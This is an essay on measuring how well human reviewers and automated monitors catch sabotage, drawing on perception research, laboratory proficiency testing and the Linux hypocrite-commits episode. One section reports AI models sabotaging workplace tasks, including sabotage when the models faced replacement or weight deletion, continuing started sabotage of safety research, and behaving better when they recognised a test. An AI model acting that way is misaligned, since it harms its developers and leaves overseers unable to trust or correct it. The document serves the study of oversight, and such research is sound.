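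Two attacks are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researcher made the choice hypothetically, after finishing all the attacks. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with the phrase "hardest to catch", because a flaw may be very hard to identify and still leave auditors uneasy about the project. A better experiment would have several authors write several attacks each, submit only the ones they are most confident in, and hand in honest work when none seems good enough.

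### What catching an overt saboteur can show

Anthropic's three saboteurs were relatively easy to catch, though some were easier than others. Treutlein and colleagues produced the training examples by instructing a Claude model to sabotage the company's work. They told it to do as much damage as possible for one saboteur and to be subtle for the other two, though the examples for those two still included some blatant acts. The automated auditing agent caught only the saboteur trained for maximum damage by itself. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behaviour.

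The sabotaging models' own behavior helped him. Their reasoning, which he could read, sometimes included an intention to sabotage Anthropic, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to the company. The large number of transcripts helped too, because the models responded to hundreds of different prompts and a single destructive action could expose them, while a person submitting one piece of work can polish it.

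Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The result supports that conclusion, though the test included only three saboteurs. The result is much weaker evidence about models that disguise sabotage as ordinary poor work, hide their intentions, or behave well whenever they notice a test. The researchers list all three cases as future work.

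The two imaginary reviewers show why success on easy items is weak evidence of skill. The stronger reviewer would catch all three of three easy items 89% of the time and the weaker one 45% of the time, so a perfect score is only about twice as likely from the stronger reviewer. With three hard items, the figures are 39% and 2%, a ratio of about twenty. An easy test is most informative when reviewers fail it, so Anthropic would have learned something alarming if Bowman had missed a saboteur that wasn't hiding.

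### Expert authors and ordinary threats

Sabotage written by experts may make reviewers look worse than they are, because most disloyal employees are not experts in deception and few have weeks to plan. OpenAI's data give this some support, since people found the bugs its contractors inserted harder to catch than ChatGPT's own mistakes. But that comparison is biased because it included only ChatGPT mistakes that a person had already caught.

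The objection is right for a typical saboteur, and the example with three levels of difficulty shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 80% of real sabotage is easy to catch, 15% is medium and 5% is hard. The average reviewer would catch 85% of it and miss 15%. A study that used only hard items would report a miss rate of 50%, more than three times the real rate.

The correction depends on knowing the real mixture, and records of past sabotage are a biased sample of it. In this example, hard items make up 3% of the sabotage that reviewers catch and 17% of what they miss, so a firm that studied only its known cases would underestimate how common skilled saboteurs are.

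The objection fails if the question is about the best saboteur. A firm with one asset it must not lose needs to know how its reviewers would do against a capable saboteur trying to destroy it, and it can't learn that from a good average across clumsy attempts.

For AI companies, the two targets may be nearly the same. Human employees vary in skill, but a company may run thousands of equally capable copies of one model. If that model were a skilled saboteur, skilled sabotage would be the typical threat. Shenoy and colleagues chose an expert as a stand-in for such a model. They set no limit on thinking time, partly because future AI agents may be able to think a great deal in a short time.

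Even so, one expert wrote all twelve of Redwood's sabotaged items, so they show only how auditors coped with that person's habits. More items from the same person would not reveal how much saboteurs differ. The researcher had the advantage of knowing the honest result, which many saboteurs would not know, but also had to attack even when the attack looked weak, which few saboteurs would have to do. It isn't clear whether the advantage or the handicap mattered more. If several people at each skill level wrote sabotage, researchers could publish a catch rate for each level, and a firm could weight those rates to match the saboteurs it expects.

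## How rare sabotage should be in the test

Researchers have to decide how many clean items to mix in with the sabotaged ones, and most mix in few or none. In the Redwood Research test, Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors sabotaged work in 55 of 104 audits. Three of the five models that Treutlein and colleagues used in the Anthropic audit were saboteurs, and every copy of the vacation program contained a vulnerability.

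Planted-sabotage studies may overstate how often reviewers catch sabotage, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely turns up. If this is as true of reading code as of other searches, and real sabotage is much rarer than planted sabotage, reviewers at work will miss more than reviewers in a study do. The high rates of sabotage in the studies are documented, but the rest of the argument needs checking, because almost all the evidence that rarity makes people miss more comes from people looking at pictures, and nobody knows how common real sabotage is.

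### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

The leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before reporting one and give up the search sooner. In code review, needing more evidence would lead a reviewer who read the sabotaged line to decide it was probably fine, while quitting early would keep them from reaching it.

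There is evidence that when targets are rare, people both apply a stricter criterion for reporting one and stop searching sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate of about half and one of 30% or less. The criterion was stricter at the low base rate by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large difference. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could be chance. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

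The figure of 1.8 is probably too high, though the direction of the effect seems right. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which often means that weak results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found it in trained screeners, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

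For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist, and nobody reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Another nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours.

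The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that may be chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. These rates give a criterion (c) of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, and a sensitivity (d′) of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, the difference in sensitivity could easily be chance.

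The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that people should try harder when the patients seem real, so a difference in motivation would have produced fewer misses in the clinic. That reasonably answers the concern about effort, but people who know they are taking a test may also look harder because they expect to find something. This hardly matters for our purposes, because anyone who applies a laboratory catch rate to ordinary code review is also applying a laboratory result to a workplace, and will want to know the full difference in catch rates between the two.

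How often each kind of target appears may matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used records from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 prohibited items. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The researchers didn't control how often each item appeared, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise. Still, the result is a reason not to plant the same kind of fault fifty times, because reviewers will learn to look for it.

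### Hasty answers

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses are mistaken key presses. When the answer is nearly always "no", people get used to pressing that key and sometimes press it just as they notice a target. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools in 1,400 images each, and half of them could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

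The table shows the results. I have worked out d′ and c from the average rates of the group that couldn't make corrections.

| Images with a tool | Misses without correction | False alarms without correction | d′ | c | Misses with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 | 10% |

Each false alarm rate comes from fewer than ten false alarms, so d′ and c are rough estimates, but they fit the usual pattern of constant sensitivity and a stricter criterion. The people who could correct their responses took back many of their misses, and before those corrections they had missed about as many tools as the other group. Some of them had pressed the wrong key, so a rise in c doesn't show that people weighed the evidence and found it too weak.

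Fleck and Mitroff go too far in concluding that the base rate has no effect on errors when people can correct them. Misses in the correction group still rose from 4% to 10%, and ten people are too few to show that this rise was due to chance. In later experiments with simulated luggage, people could also correct themselves but still often missed some kinds of rare target. A correction key also can't help someone who never looked at the target. In *Exploring the boundaries of the low prevalence effect*, Rich, Kunar and colleagues found the effect in both an easy search and a hard one, but with different causes.

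The students in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per image on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explained misses in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Six years later, Evans and colleagues did find more misses in radiology at a low base rate. Code reviewers work even more slowly and can change their minds until they submit a review, so radiologists are a better guide to how they behave than the students are.

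### From pictures to code

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the effect on written material. Participants in a simulated clerical job each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This is evidence that the effect isn't confined to pictures, but the experiment was small. The security company Kaspersky puts the sample at 33 students, and each participant at the 1% rate would have seen only three attacks.

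None of these experiments covers code review, where there are reasons to expect a different result. Reviewers find ordinary flaws in much of the code they read, so they don't get used to answering "nothing here". They also read the code in order rather than scanning it for a shape. But players of Airport Scanner often found common items and still missed the rare ones, so finding ordinary bugs may not keep a reviewer alert to sabotage.

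Rarity can even make people less strict. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items into categories without learning whether they were right. When one category became rare, people began to include borderline cases in it. A reviewer who has seen no sabotage for a year might similarly start to find clumsy code suspicious. Feedback usually reverses this pattern, because people who hear "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times come to expect nothing. In visual search, rarity made people stricter, and feedback after every answer made this effect much larger.

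Code reviewers seldom learn what they missed, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much rarity affects them. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants still missed tools three times as often at 2% prevalence as at 50%. They had told participants before each set of images how common the tools would be, which suggests that expecting few targets is enough to increase misses. Most code reviewers presumably expect very little sabotage, so I think rarity probably increases misses in code review too, but we can't estimate by how much from studies of luggage or mammograms.

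### How often AI models sabotage their work

AI developers have begun to measure how often their models commit sabotage when they have the chance. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested Gemini models in 17 simulated workplace scenarios that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the trajectories. Much of this came from what the researchers call overeagerness, where the models played a role too keenly or pursued a goal too hard. Sabotage generally fell close to zero when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour.

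In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The post *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. The overall rate rose to as much as 8% when the automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute tested four Claude models as research assistants inside an AI company. Kirk, Souly and colleagues report in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* that no model began to sabotage safety research unprompted. They also placed the models partway through trajectories where earlier steps had already started to undermine the research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none.

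These results support the claim that sabotage is rare, at least for the models tested, which have since been replaced by newer ones. They don't give a base rate for real work. The scenarios offered more temptation than ordinary tasks, which should push the measured rate up. The models also sometimes recognised that they were in a test, and the DeepMind team found that this usually made Gemini behave better, which pushes the measured rate down. A count of zero is also consistent with a low rate of sabotage. A model that sabotages 1% of its tasks still has about a one in twenty chance of showing no sabotage in 300 runs.

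The average sabotage rate across well-behaved models is also a poor guide to the rate in a badly behaved one. Suppose a company starts using a model that sabotages 10% of its tasks from the first day. Reviewers who saw almost no sabotage over the past year will still expect almost none. If people miss rare targets because they don't expect them, a realistic test has to reproduce that long uneventful period as well as the 10% base rate.

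### The value of an alarm

Apart from its effect on reviewers, a low base rate makes each alarm less trustworthy. With p for the base rate, H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Ann, the imaginary reviewer who catches 80% of sabotaged items and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones, would do as follows with 10,000 items if her two rates stayed the same:

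| Base rate | Sabotaged items flagged | Clean items flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

At a base rate of 1%, somebody would have to investigate about 25 false alarms for each real case, and Redwood's auditors would do worse. If we count an audit as an alarm when the auditor put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more, they raised 30 alarms in the 55 sabotaged cases and 17 in the 49 honest ones, so 64% of their alarms were right. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that only 1.6% would be right at a base rate of 1%.

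At a base rate of 1%, half of Ann's alarms would be right if she still caught 80% of the sabotage but flagged only 0.8% of clean items. That would require a d′ of about 3.2, almost twice her current 1.68.

In practice, people with so many false alarms don't carry on as before. They start to demand more evidence, which is often sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, a reviewer makes the fewest errors with this criterion:

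c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

For Ann, this gives a c of 0 when half of the items are sabotaged and 2.7 when 1% are. At 2.7 she would catch only 3% of the sabotage, but she would judge more items correctly than at 0, because nearly all of them are clean. Evans and colleagues therefore think the prevalence effect is probably useful in most of life and harmful in jobs such as cancer screening. A missed act of sabotage can do far more harm than an hour spent on a false alarm. If it is 99 times as harmful, Ann's best criterion at a base rate of 1% goes back to 0.

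Most people fall somewhere between these extremes. The criterion of Fleck and Mitroff's participants was 0.78 higher at a base rate of 2% than at 50%. If Ann's rose by the same amount, she would catch 52% of sabotaged items and flag 5% of clean ones. At a base rate of 2%, 17% of her alarms would then be right, compared with 8% if her criterion hadn't changed. In a study with a base rate of 50%, she would catch 80% of sabotage, but at work she would miss nearly half.

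### The cost of a realistic base rate

Researchers could avoid these calculations by testing reviewers at a realistic base rate, but this takes a lot of reviewing time. A study with 100 sabotaged items at a base rate of 1% needs 9,900 clean ones. If each item takes half an hour to review, that is 5,000 hours of work, or about two and a half years for one full-time reviewer. A study with the same 100 sabotaged items at a base rate of 50% would take 100 hours. With Redwood's ninety minutes per item, the 1% study would take 15,000 hours.

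Using fewer sabotaged items saves money but makes the result less precise. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way if reviewers catch 80 of 100 sabotaged items, but about 25 points if they catch 8 of 10. In a test with 100 sabotaged items out of 10,000, the 9,900 clean items measure the false alarm rate far more precisely than necessary.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. The review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year but can't read that many in an afternoon. This is why so many of the experiments use students and simple pictures.

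### Cheaper tests

The easiest improvement is to ask reviewers how likely sabotage is instead of asking for a yes or no. Redwood's auditors gave a probability of sabotage for each item, so Shenoy and colleagues could calculate the results at any threshold. At a threshold of 30%, the auditors would have caught 82% of the sabotaged items and flagged 73% of the honest ones. At 54%, they would have caught 51% and flagged 31%. A reader who expects reviewers at work to flag items less readily can look up the catch rate at a higher threshold. This accounts for a change in threshold, but it can't show what would happen if reviewers also gave up sooner.

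Researchers can also test at several practical base rates, such as 50%, 20% and 5%, and extrapolate to lower ones, but the result depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion changed roughly in a straight line with the base rate. If so, going from 1% to 0.1% makes almost no difference, because the base rate changes by less than one percentage point. Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, which means that a drop from 1% to 0.1% reduces detection as much as a drop from 10% to 1%. Fleck and Mitroff's figures also fit a logarithm, as the criterion, c, rose by about 0.4 each time the base rate fell to a fifth. Most of the low base rates that Caruso and colleagues examined were between 2% and 5%, so their straight line is weak evidence about anything below 1%. I would use the logarithm because it is more cautious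 and has better support at very low frequencies.

Another approach is to change reviewers' beliefs about how common sabotage is. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 290 people who looked for cancerous white blood cells on a platform where users compete to label medical images. Two thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. People learned the right answer after each of the other images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images with feedback for some groups and in 50% for others.

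When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the healthy ones. When 50% of the feedback images did, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms. Cancerous cells still appeared in 20% of the images without feedback, but people in the 50% condition saw them in about 30% of all images, so their expectations weren't far from what they saw.

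Giving reviewers balanced feedback is an easy way to make them more alert, but it can make a study's results misleading because the reviewers come to expect sabotage. The study's catch rate applies at work only if the firm gives its reviewers the same feedback there.

Adding more reviewers doesn't always solve the problem either. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which students classified the same kind of cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person catches a target with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three catches it with probability:

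p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote misses less sabotage than a single reviewer whenever each reviewer misses less than half of it. The effect grows with the size of the group and the difficulty of the target. If each of seven reviewers misses 60% of the sabotage, their majority misses 71%. If each misses 40%, the majority misses 29%. A firm that tested its reviewers at a base rate of 50% might see them miss 40% and decide to rely on majority votes. If they then missed 60% at work, the majority would miss more sabotage than a single reviewer.

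Graded answers helped here too. In the groups with feedback images at 20%, a yes-or-no vote of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other participants gave probabilities, which Epping and colleagues adjusted with this formula:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the probability that people gave and f is the corrected probability. The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. A positive β raises the estimates of people who are too reluctant to report cancer. After each person's answers were corrected separately, individuals still missed 58% of cancers. Also correcting the average of nine people's answers reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. A firm could similarly use planted sabotage to learn how much suspicion from a group of its reviewers should count as an alarm.

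However, planting sabotage changes how well reviewers find it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. Adding 50 images that contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped people find more of the Ts in the original images without raising more false alarms. But when people had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added images. If researchers keep planting one kind of sabotage, reviewers may get better at finding that kind but not the kinds a real saboteur would use.

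A higher base rate can be realistic if an automated monitor checks all the work first and human reviewers see only what it flags. Suppose 1% of the work is sabotaged, and the monitor flags 90% of the sabotaged items and 10% of the clean ones. About 8% of what the reviewers see is then sabotaged, so a test of those reviewers needs about 1,100 clean items for 100 sabotaged ones, instead of 9,900. The test should also use only items the monitor has flagged, since flagged clean work is harder to tell from sabotage than other clean work.

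Without a filter, the best plan is probably to use the same items twice, as Evans and colleagues did. Reviewers first read 100 sabotaged changes mixed with about 9,900 ordinary ones that they would have had to read anyway, so this stage adds only about 50 hours of reviewing. The researchers have to stop each planted change before it goes into use, and they can't be certain that all the ordinary changes are clean. Later, different reviewers read the same 100 sabotaged changes in a laboratory, mixed with 100 clean ones. The difference between the two catch rates estimates how much laboratory results overstate reviewers' performance at work. Studies of luggage or mammograms can't provide that estimate for a software firm.

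## What reviewers are told

Anyone who plants sabotage has to decide how much to tell reviewers beforehand. In one experiment with developers, adding a request to look for security problems roughly tripled the catch rate. The radiologists who missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic also knew that the laboratory sessions were part of a study.

Disclosure ranges from nothing at all to a description of the sabotage:

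| Level of disclosure | What reviewers hear |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No mention of a study, because the item arrives with their ordinary work |
| A general request | "Please review this change." |
| A request to look for security problems | "Please review this change for security problems." |
| The presence of sabotage | "Somebody has sabotaged some of these changes." |
| The base rate | "Somebody has sabotaged one in ten of these changes." |
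| The kind of sabotage | "Look for missing checks on what users type in." |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems directs their attention to those problems, and telling them the base rate of sabotage affects how suspicious they are. Reviewers who aren't told the base rate will still guess it.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) criticizes the tests that forensic examiners take and describes one from 2023 in which firearms examiners had to say which of four bullets came from a known gun. None of the bullets had. One was easy to rule out, but examiners wrongly matched the other three to the gun about 19% of the time. Error rates on such tests are usually 1% or less. A professional association investigated and found that some examiners had let expectations or irrelevant information influence them. Researchers who don't tell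 reviewers the base rate of sabotage should therefore ask them afterwards what rate they assumed.

### Asking developers to look for security problems

In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues gave 150 developers the same 160-line Java change, which registered users for a web service. It contained two planted vulnerabilities. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

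The researchers randomly assigned each developer to one of four groups. One group received only a general request to review the change. A second group also learned that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same security instructions and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, and the other's had seven questions chosen to fit this change. Both checklists covered the planted vulnerabilities.

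| Instructions | Developers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security request | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security request and 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security request and 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that developers who focused on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio. In the general group, 8 of 33 people (24%) found at least one vulnerability, compared with 84 of 117 (72%) in the other three groups combined. The catch rate was therefore about three times as high, while the odds were about eight times as high, at 2.5 (84 to 33) compared with 0.32 (8 to 25).

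The effect also depended on the flaw. Developers in the general group who missed the logged password most often said they had been focusing on something other than security. Those who missed the weak algorithm most often said they lacked the knowledge or experience. Asking reviewers to look for security problems can redirect their attention, but it can't teach them that MD5 is unsafe. It should therefore raise the catch rate most for flaws that reviewers would recognise if they looked for them.

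Even with a checklist, one developer considered the use of MD5, a weak hash algorithm, and decided it was a good choice. Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement over the security request alone, but the groups were too small to rule out an improvement. For the shorter checklist, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the paper's regression results runs from less than half to about four times the odds of finding the weak algorithm with the security request alone.

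Most everyday code review probably resembles the general request. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) surveyed 182 developers, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software. Only nine mentioned security when asked what they focused on in review, but 111 said they always considered it once the researchers brought it up. A firm that asks its developers whether they check for security problems is therefore likely to get a misleading answer.

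### A warning after the first review

In their experiment with the vacation program, Braz and colleagues told participants after the first review that the study was about security, and asked about their knowledge and habits. The researchers then revealed that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited anyone who hadn't found it to look again.

After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it (46%), but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did (13%). The warning raised the overall catch rate from 65% to 81% for the SQL injection and from 21% to 32% for the unchecked quantity. Of the 146 participants, 60 never found the vulnerability in their version.

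Rereading the program may account for part of this improvement, since no group reread it without a warning for comparison. The program also contained an ordinary bug, which about half of the participants had missed, and nobody reported it the second time. This suggests that rereading alone achieved little, although people searching for a vulnerability may not have bothered to report anything else.

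Most participants who found the SQL injection on the second look, after the warning, said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. A few had noticed it the first time but weren't confident that it was a problem. These explanations suggest that the warning made the first group search differently and lowered the second group's threshold for reporting a problem. Researchers can't use the catch rates to separate the two effects, because neither experiment included a version of the code without a vulnerability.

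A warning can also mislead reviewers. In eight explanations, people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

### Announced and disguised tests in laboratories

Medical and forensic laboratories provide a more direct test of disclosure. They regularly take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose correct results the organisers already know. Laboratories usually know which samples are tests, but organisers can disguise a test sample as ordinary work.

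Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, tested up to 42 certified laboratories with the same blood samples, both announced and disguised. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was larger. Laboratories gave unacceptable results for 4.5% of the announced samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

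Parsons and colleagues considered most of these differences too small to matter clinically. But of the 22 laboratories in the first phase, seven passed with announced samples and failed with disguised ones. An announced test can therefore measure average laboratory performance fairly accurately but miss the laboratories that most need attention.

Laboratories may do better on announced tests because they do more work on them. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, though they normally measure a sample once. If a single measurement fell outside the acceptable range 17.7% of the time, and its errors were random and followed a bell curve, the average of two measurements would fall outside the range only about 5.6% of the time. Measuring twice could therefore explain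 most of the difference that Parsons and colleagues found. Similarly, a code reviewer who knows that a change is a test can read it twice.

Other comparisons mostly found the same pattern, but they were less well controlled. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988), fifty laboratories appeared to miss more drugs in disguised samples, though the organisers had significant difficulties with the disguised tests. Reilly et al. (1999), in *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, compared announced tests with laboratories' routine identification of fungi from patients. Error rates were similar for the yeast *Candida albicans* but significantly higher in routine work for several other common fungi. The announced tests used specimens grown in ideal conditions, which may have made them easier to identify.

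Announcing a test may improve sensitivity as well as change the criterion. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a national study from 1977 in which laboratories made more false negatives and more false positives on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests. If knowing had only made the staff more suspicious, they would have had fewer misses but more false alarms. If the same happens in code review, researchers can't reproduce the results of an unannounced study by asking reviewers for graded answers in an announced one and choosing a higher threshold.

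Disguised tests don't always uncover many errors, however. The Houston Forensic Science Center's staff completed 901 disguised cases between 2015 and 2018, and Hundl and colleagues report satisfactory results in all of them. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) found no false matches or false exclusions in 51 disguised cases from the same laboratory, although examiners called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive. These results suggest that a laboratory can avoid outright errors even when its staff don't know which cases are tests. But there was no matching set of announced cases, so we can't tell whether telling staff which cases were tests would have made a difference.

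### One engineer with two jobs

Telling reviewers about sabotage inflates a catch rate only if they know more in the study than they would at work. Suppose an engineer reviews her colleagues' code and also audits AI agents' work for sabotage. If a request to look for sabotage affects her as the security request affected the developers in *Less is More*, she has a 21% chance of catching a weak password algorithm in her colleagues' code and a 61% chance of catching the same algorithm in an agent's work.

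Each figure is accurate for the kind of review it describes. A firm that used the 61% detection rate to judge its everyday code review would overestimate its protection almost threefold. If a firm tested its auditors with only a general request, it would conclude that they miss 79% of such flaws, when they actually miss 39%. Auditors are warned as part of their job, so a study of auditors should warn them too.

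Researchers can still tell auditors too much. On Fridays, Dana knows to look for sabotage but doesn't know whether there is any. If a researcher tells her that half of the items are sabotaged, or that this particular item is, she knows more than she would in a real audit. Researchers match a real audit most closely when they tell auditors to look for sabotage and honestly add that there may be none.

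Dana's two jobs may also affect each other. If she finds real sabotage one Friday, she may read her colleagues' code more suspiciously on Monday. If she finds none for a year, her audits may become routine and she may look for sabotage less carefully, despite being asked to. The developers in *Less is More* did a single review immediately after reading their instructions, so the 61% describes reviewers who had just been warned. Her employer would do better to test her in both jobs and repeat the tests some months later. It should assign the planted flaws to the two jobs at random, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of disclosure.

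Everyday review is harder to imitate than an audit, because even reviewers given only a general request know they are in a study. The laboratory results suggest this makes them more careful than usual. However, Braz and colleagues point out that developers have more at stake when they review their own projects, which could make them more careful at work. Studies that use a general request could therefore overstate or understate the catch rate in everyday review, and the obvious way to find out is not to tell reviewers they are being studied.

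### The Linux experiment

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to submit deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. The kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had not agreed to take part. The researchers called the patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to the code). Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that the project involved five patches from two invented accounts.

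The dispute became public in April 2021, when further patches from the university raised suspicion. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones. The Linux Foundation, which supports the project, and its technical advisory board asked the researchers to give a full account of the flawed patches and to withdraw their paper. The board said the more recent patches seemed to have been submitted in good faith. Its full review found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

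The researchers published an apology within days of the ban. The University of Minnesota's computer science department apologised again on 9 May for the extra work caused by an "inappropriately designed" project. Its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) also confirmed the board's findings, apart from one missing email address. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes the board's recommendations, which included working with researchers on a document about best practices.

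Asking each reviewer beforehand would have spoiled the test, because a maintainer who knows that a flawed patch is coming will look for it. But rather than asking nobody, the researchers could have sought permission from a few of the project's leaders, who could have kept the secret and stopped the patches in time.

The experiment also had little chance of producing a useful catch rate. Even if maintainers had caught all five flawed patches, their long-run catch rate could have been as low as 55%. No flawed code reached the main version, but this doesn't show that maintainers caught every flaw, because a patch can fail to get in for unrelated reasons. The experiment produced only weak evidence, yet it forced kernel developers to recheck the university's earlier work, which included nearly 400 bug-fix patches since 2018.

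### Consent without giving away the test

Researchers can ask for consent without revealing a study's full purpose, a practice called partial disclosure. In both of their experiments, Braz and colleagues told volunteers that the research aimed to improve code review, explained how they would handle the data, and got their consent. They left out the focus on security because people who guess a study's purpose may change their behaviour to fit it. Partial disclosure is easiest to justify when the missing detail wouldn't have changed a reasonable person's decision to take part.

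Partial disclosure also requires a debriefing, in which the researchers explain what they withheld. As soon as participants in *Less is More* had submitted their reviews, they saw where both vulnerabilities were and what damage these could do. The researchers then asked why they had found or missed each one, and learned that some lacked knowledge while others had been looking for something else. Participants in the vacation experiment also decided at the end whether to allow their anonymous data into a public dataset, when they knew what the study had been about. When all the reviewers work for one firm, researchers may need to wait until everyone has finished before debriefing anyone, since people who have heard the answer can tell their colleagues.

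Workplace tests can use standing disclosure, in which staff know that tests happen but not which items are tests. The Houston laboratory runs its programme this way. A quality division separate from the analysts prepares the disguised cases, which make up about 5% of the work. Several police officers have allowed the division to submit requests in their names, and it tells them each time. It also keeps invented suspects' fingerprints out of state and national databases.

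Analysts who think they have spotted a test can say so and explain why. They receive a gift card if they are right and pay a dollar if they are wrong. They recognised 51 of the 901 completed cases (about 6%), sometimes because the handwriting on a form was too neat or a gun came from the laboratory's own collection. Researchers who plant sabotage should also collect such suspicions and report the recognised items separately, because a reviewer who recognises a test has, in effect, been told about it.

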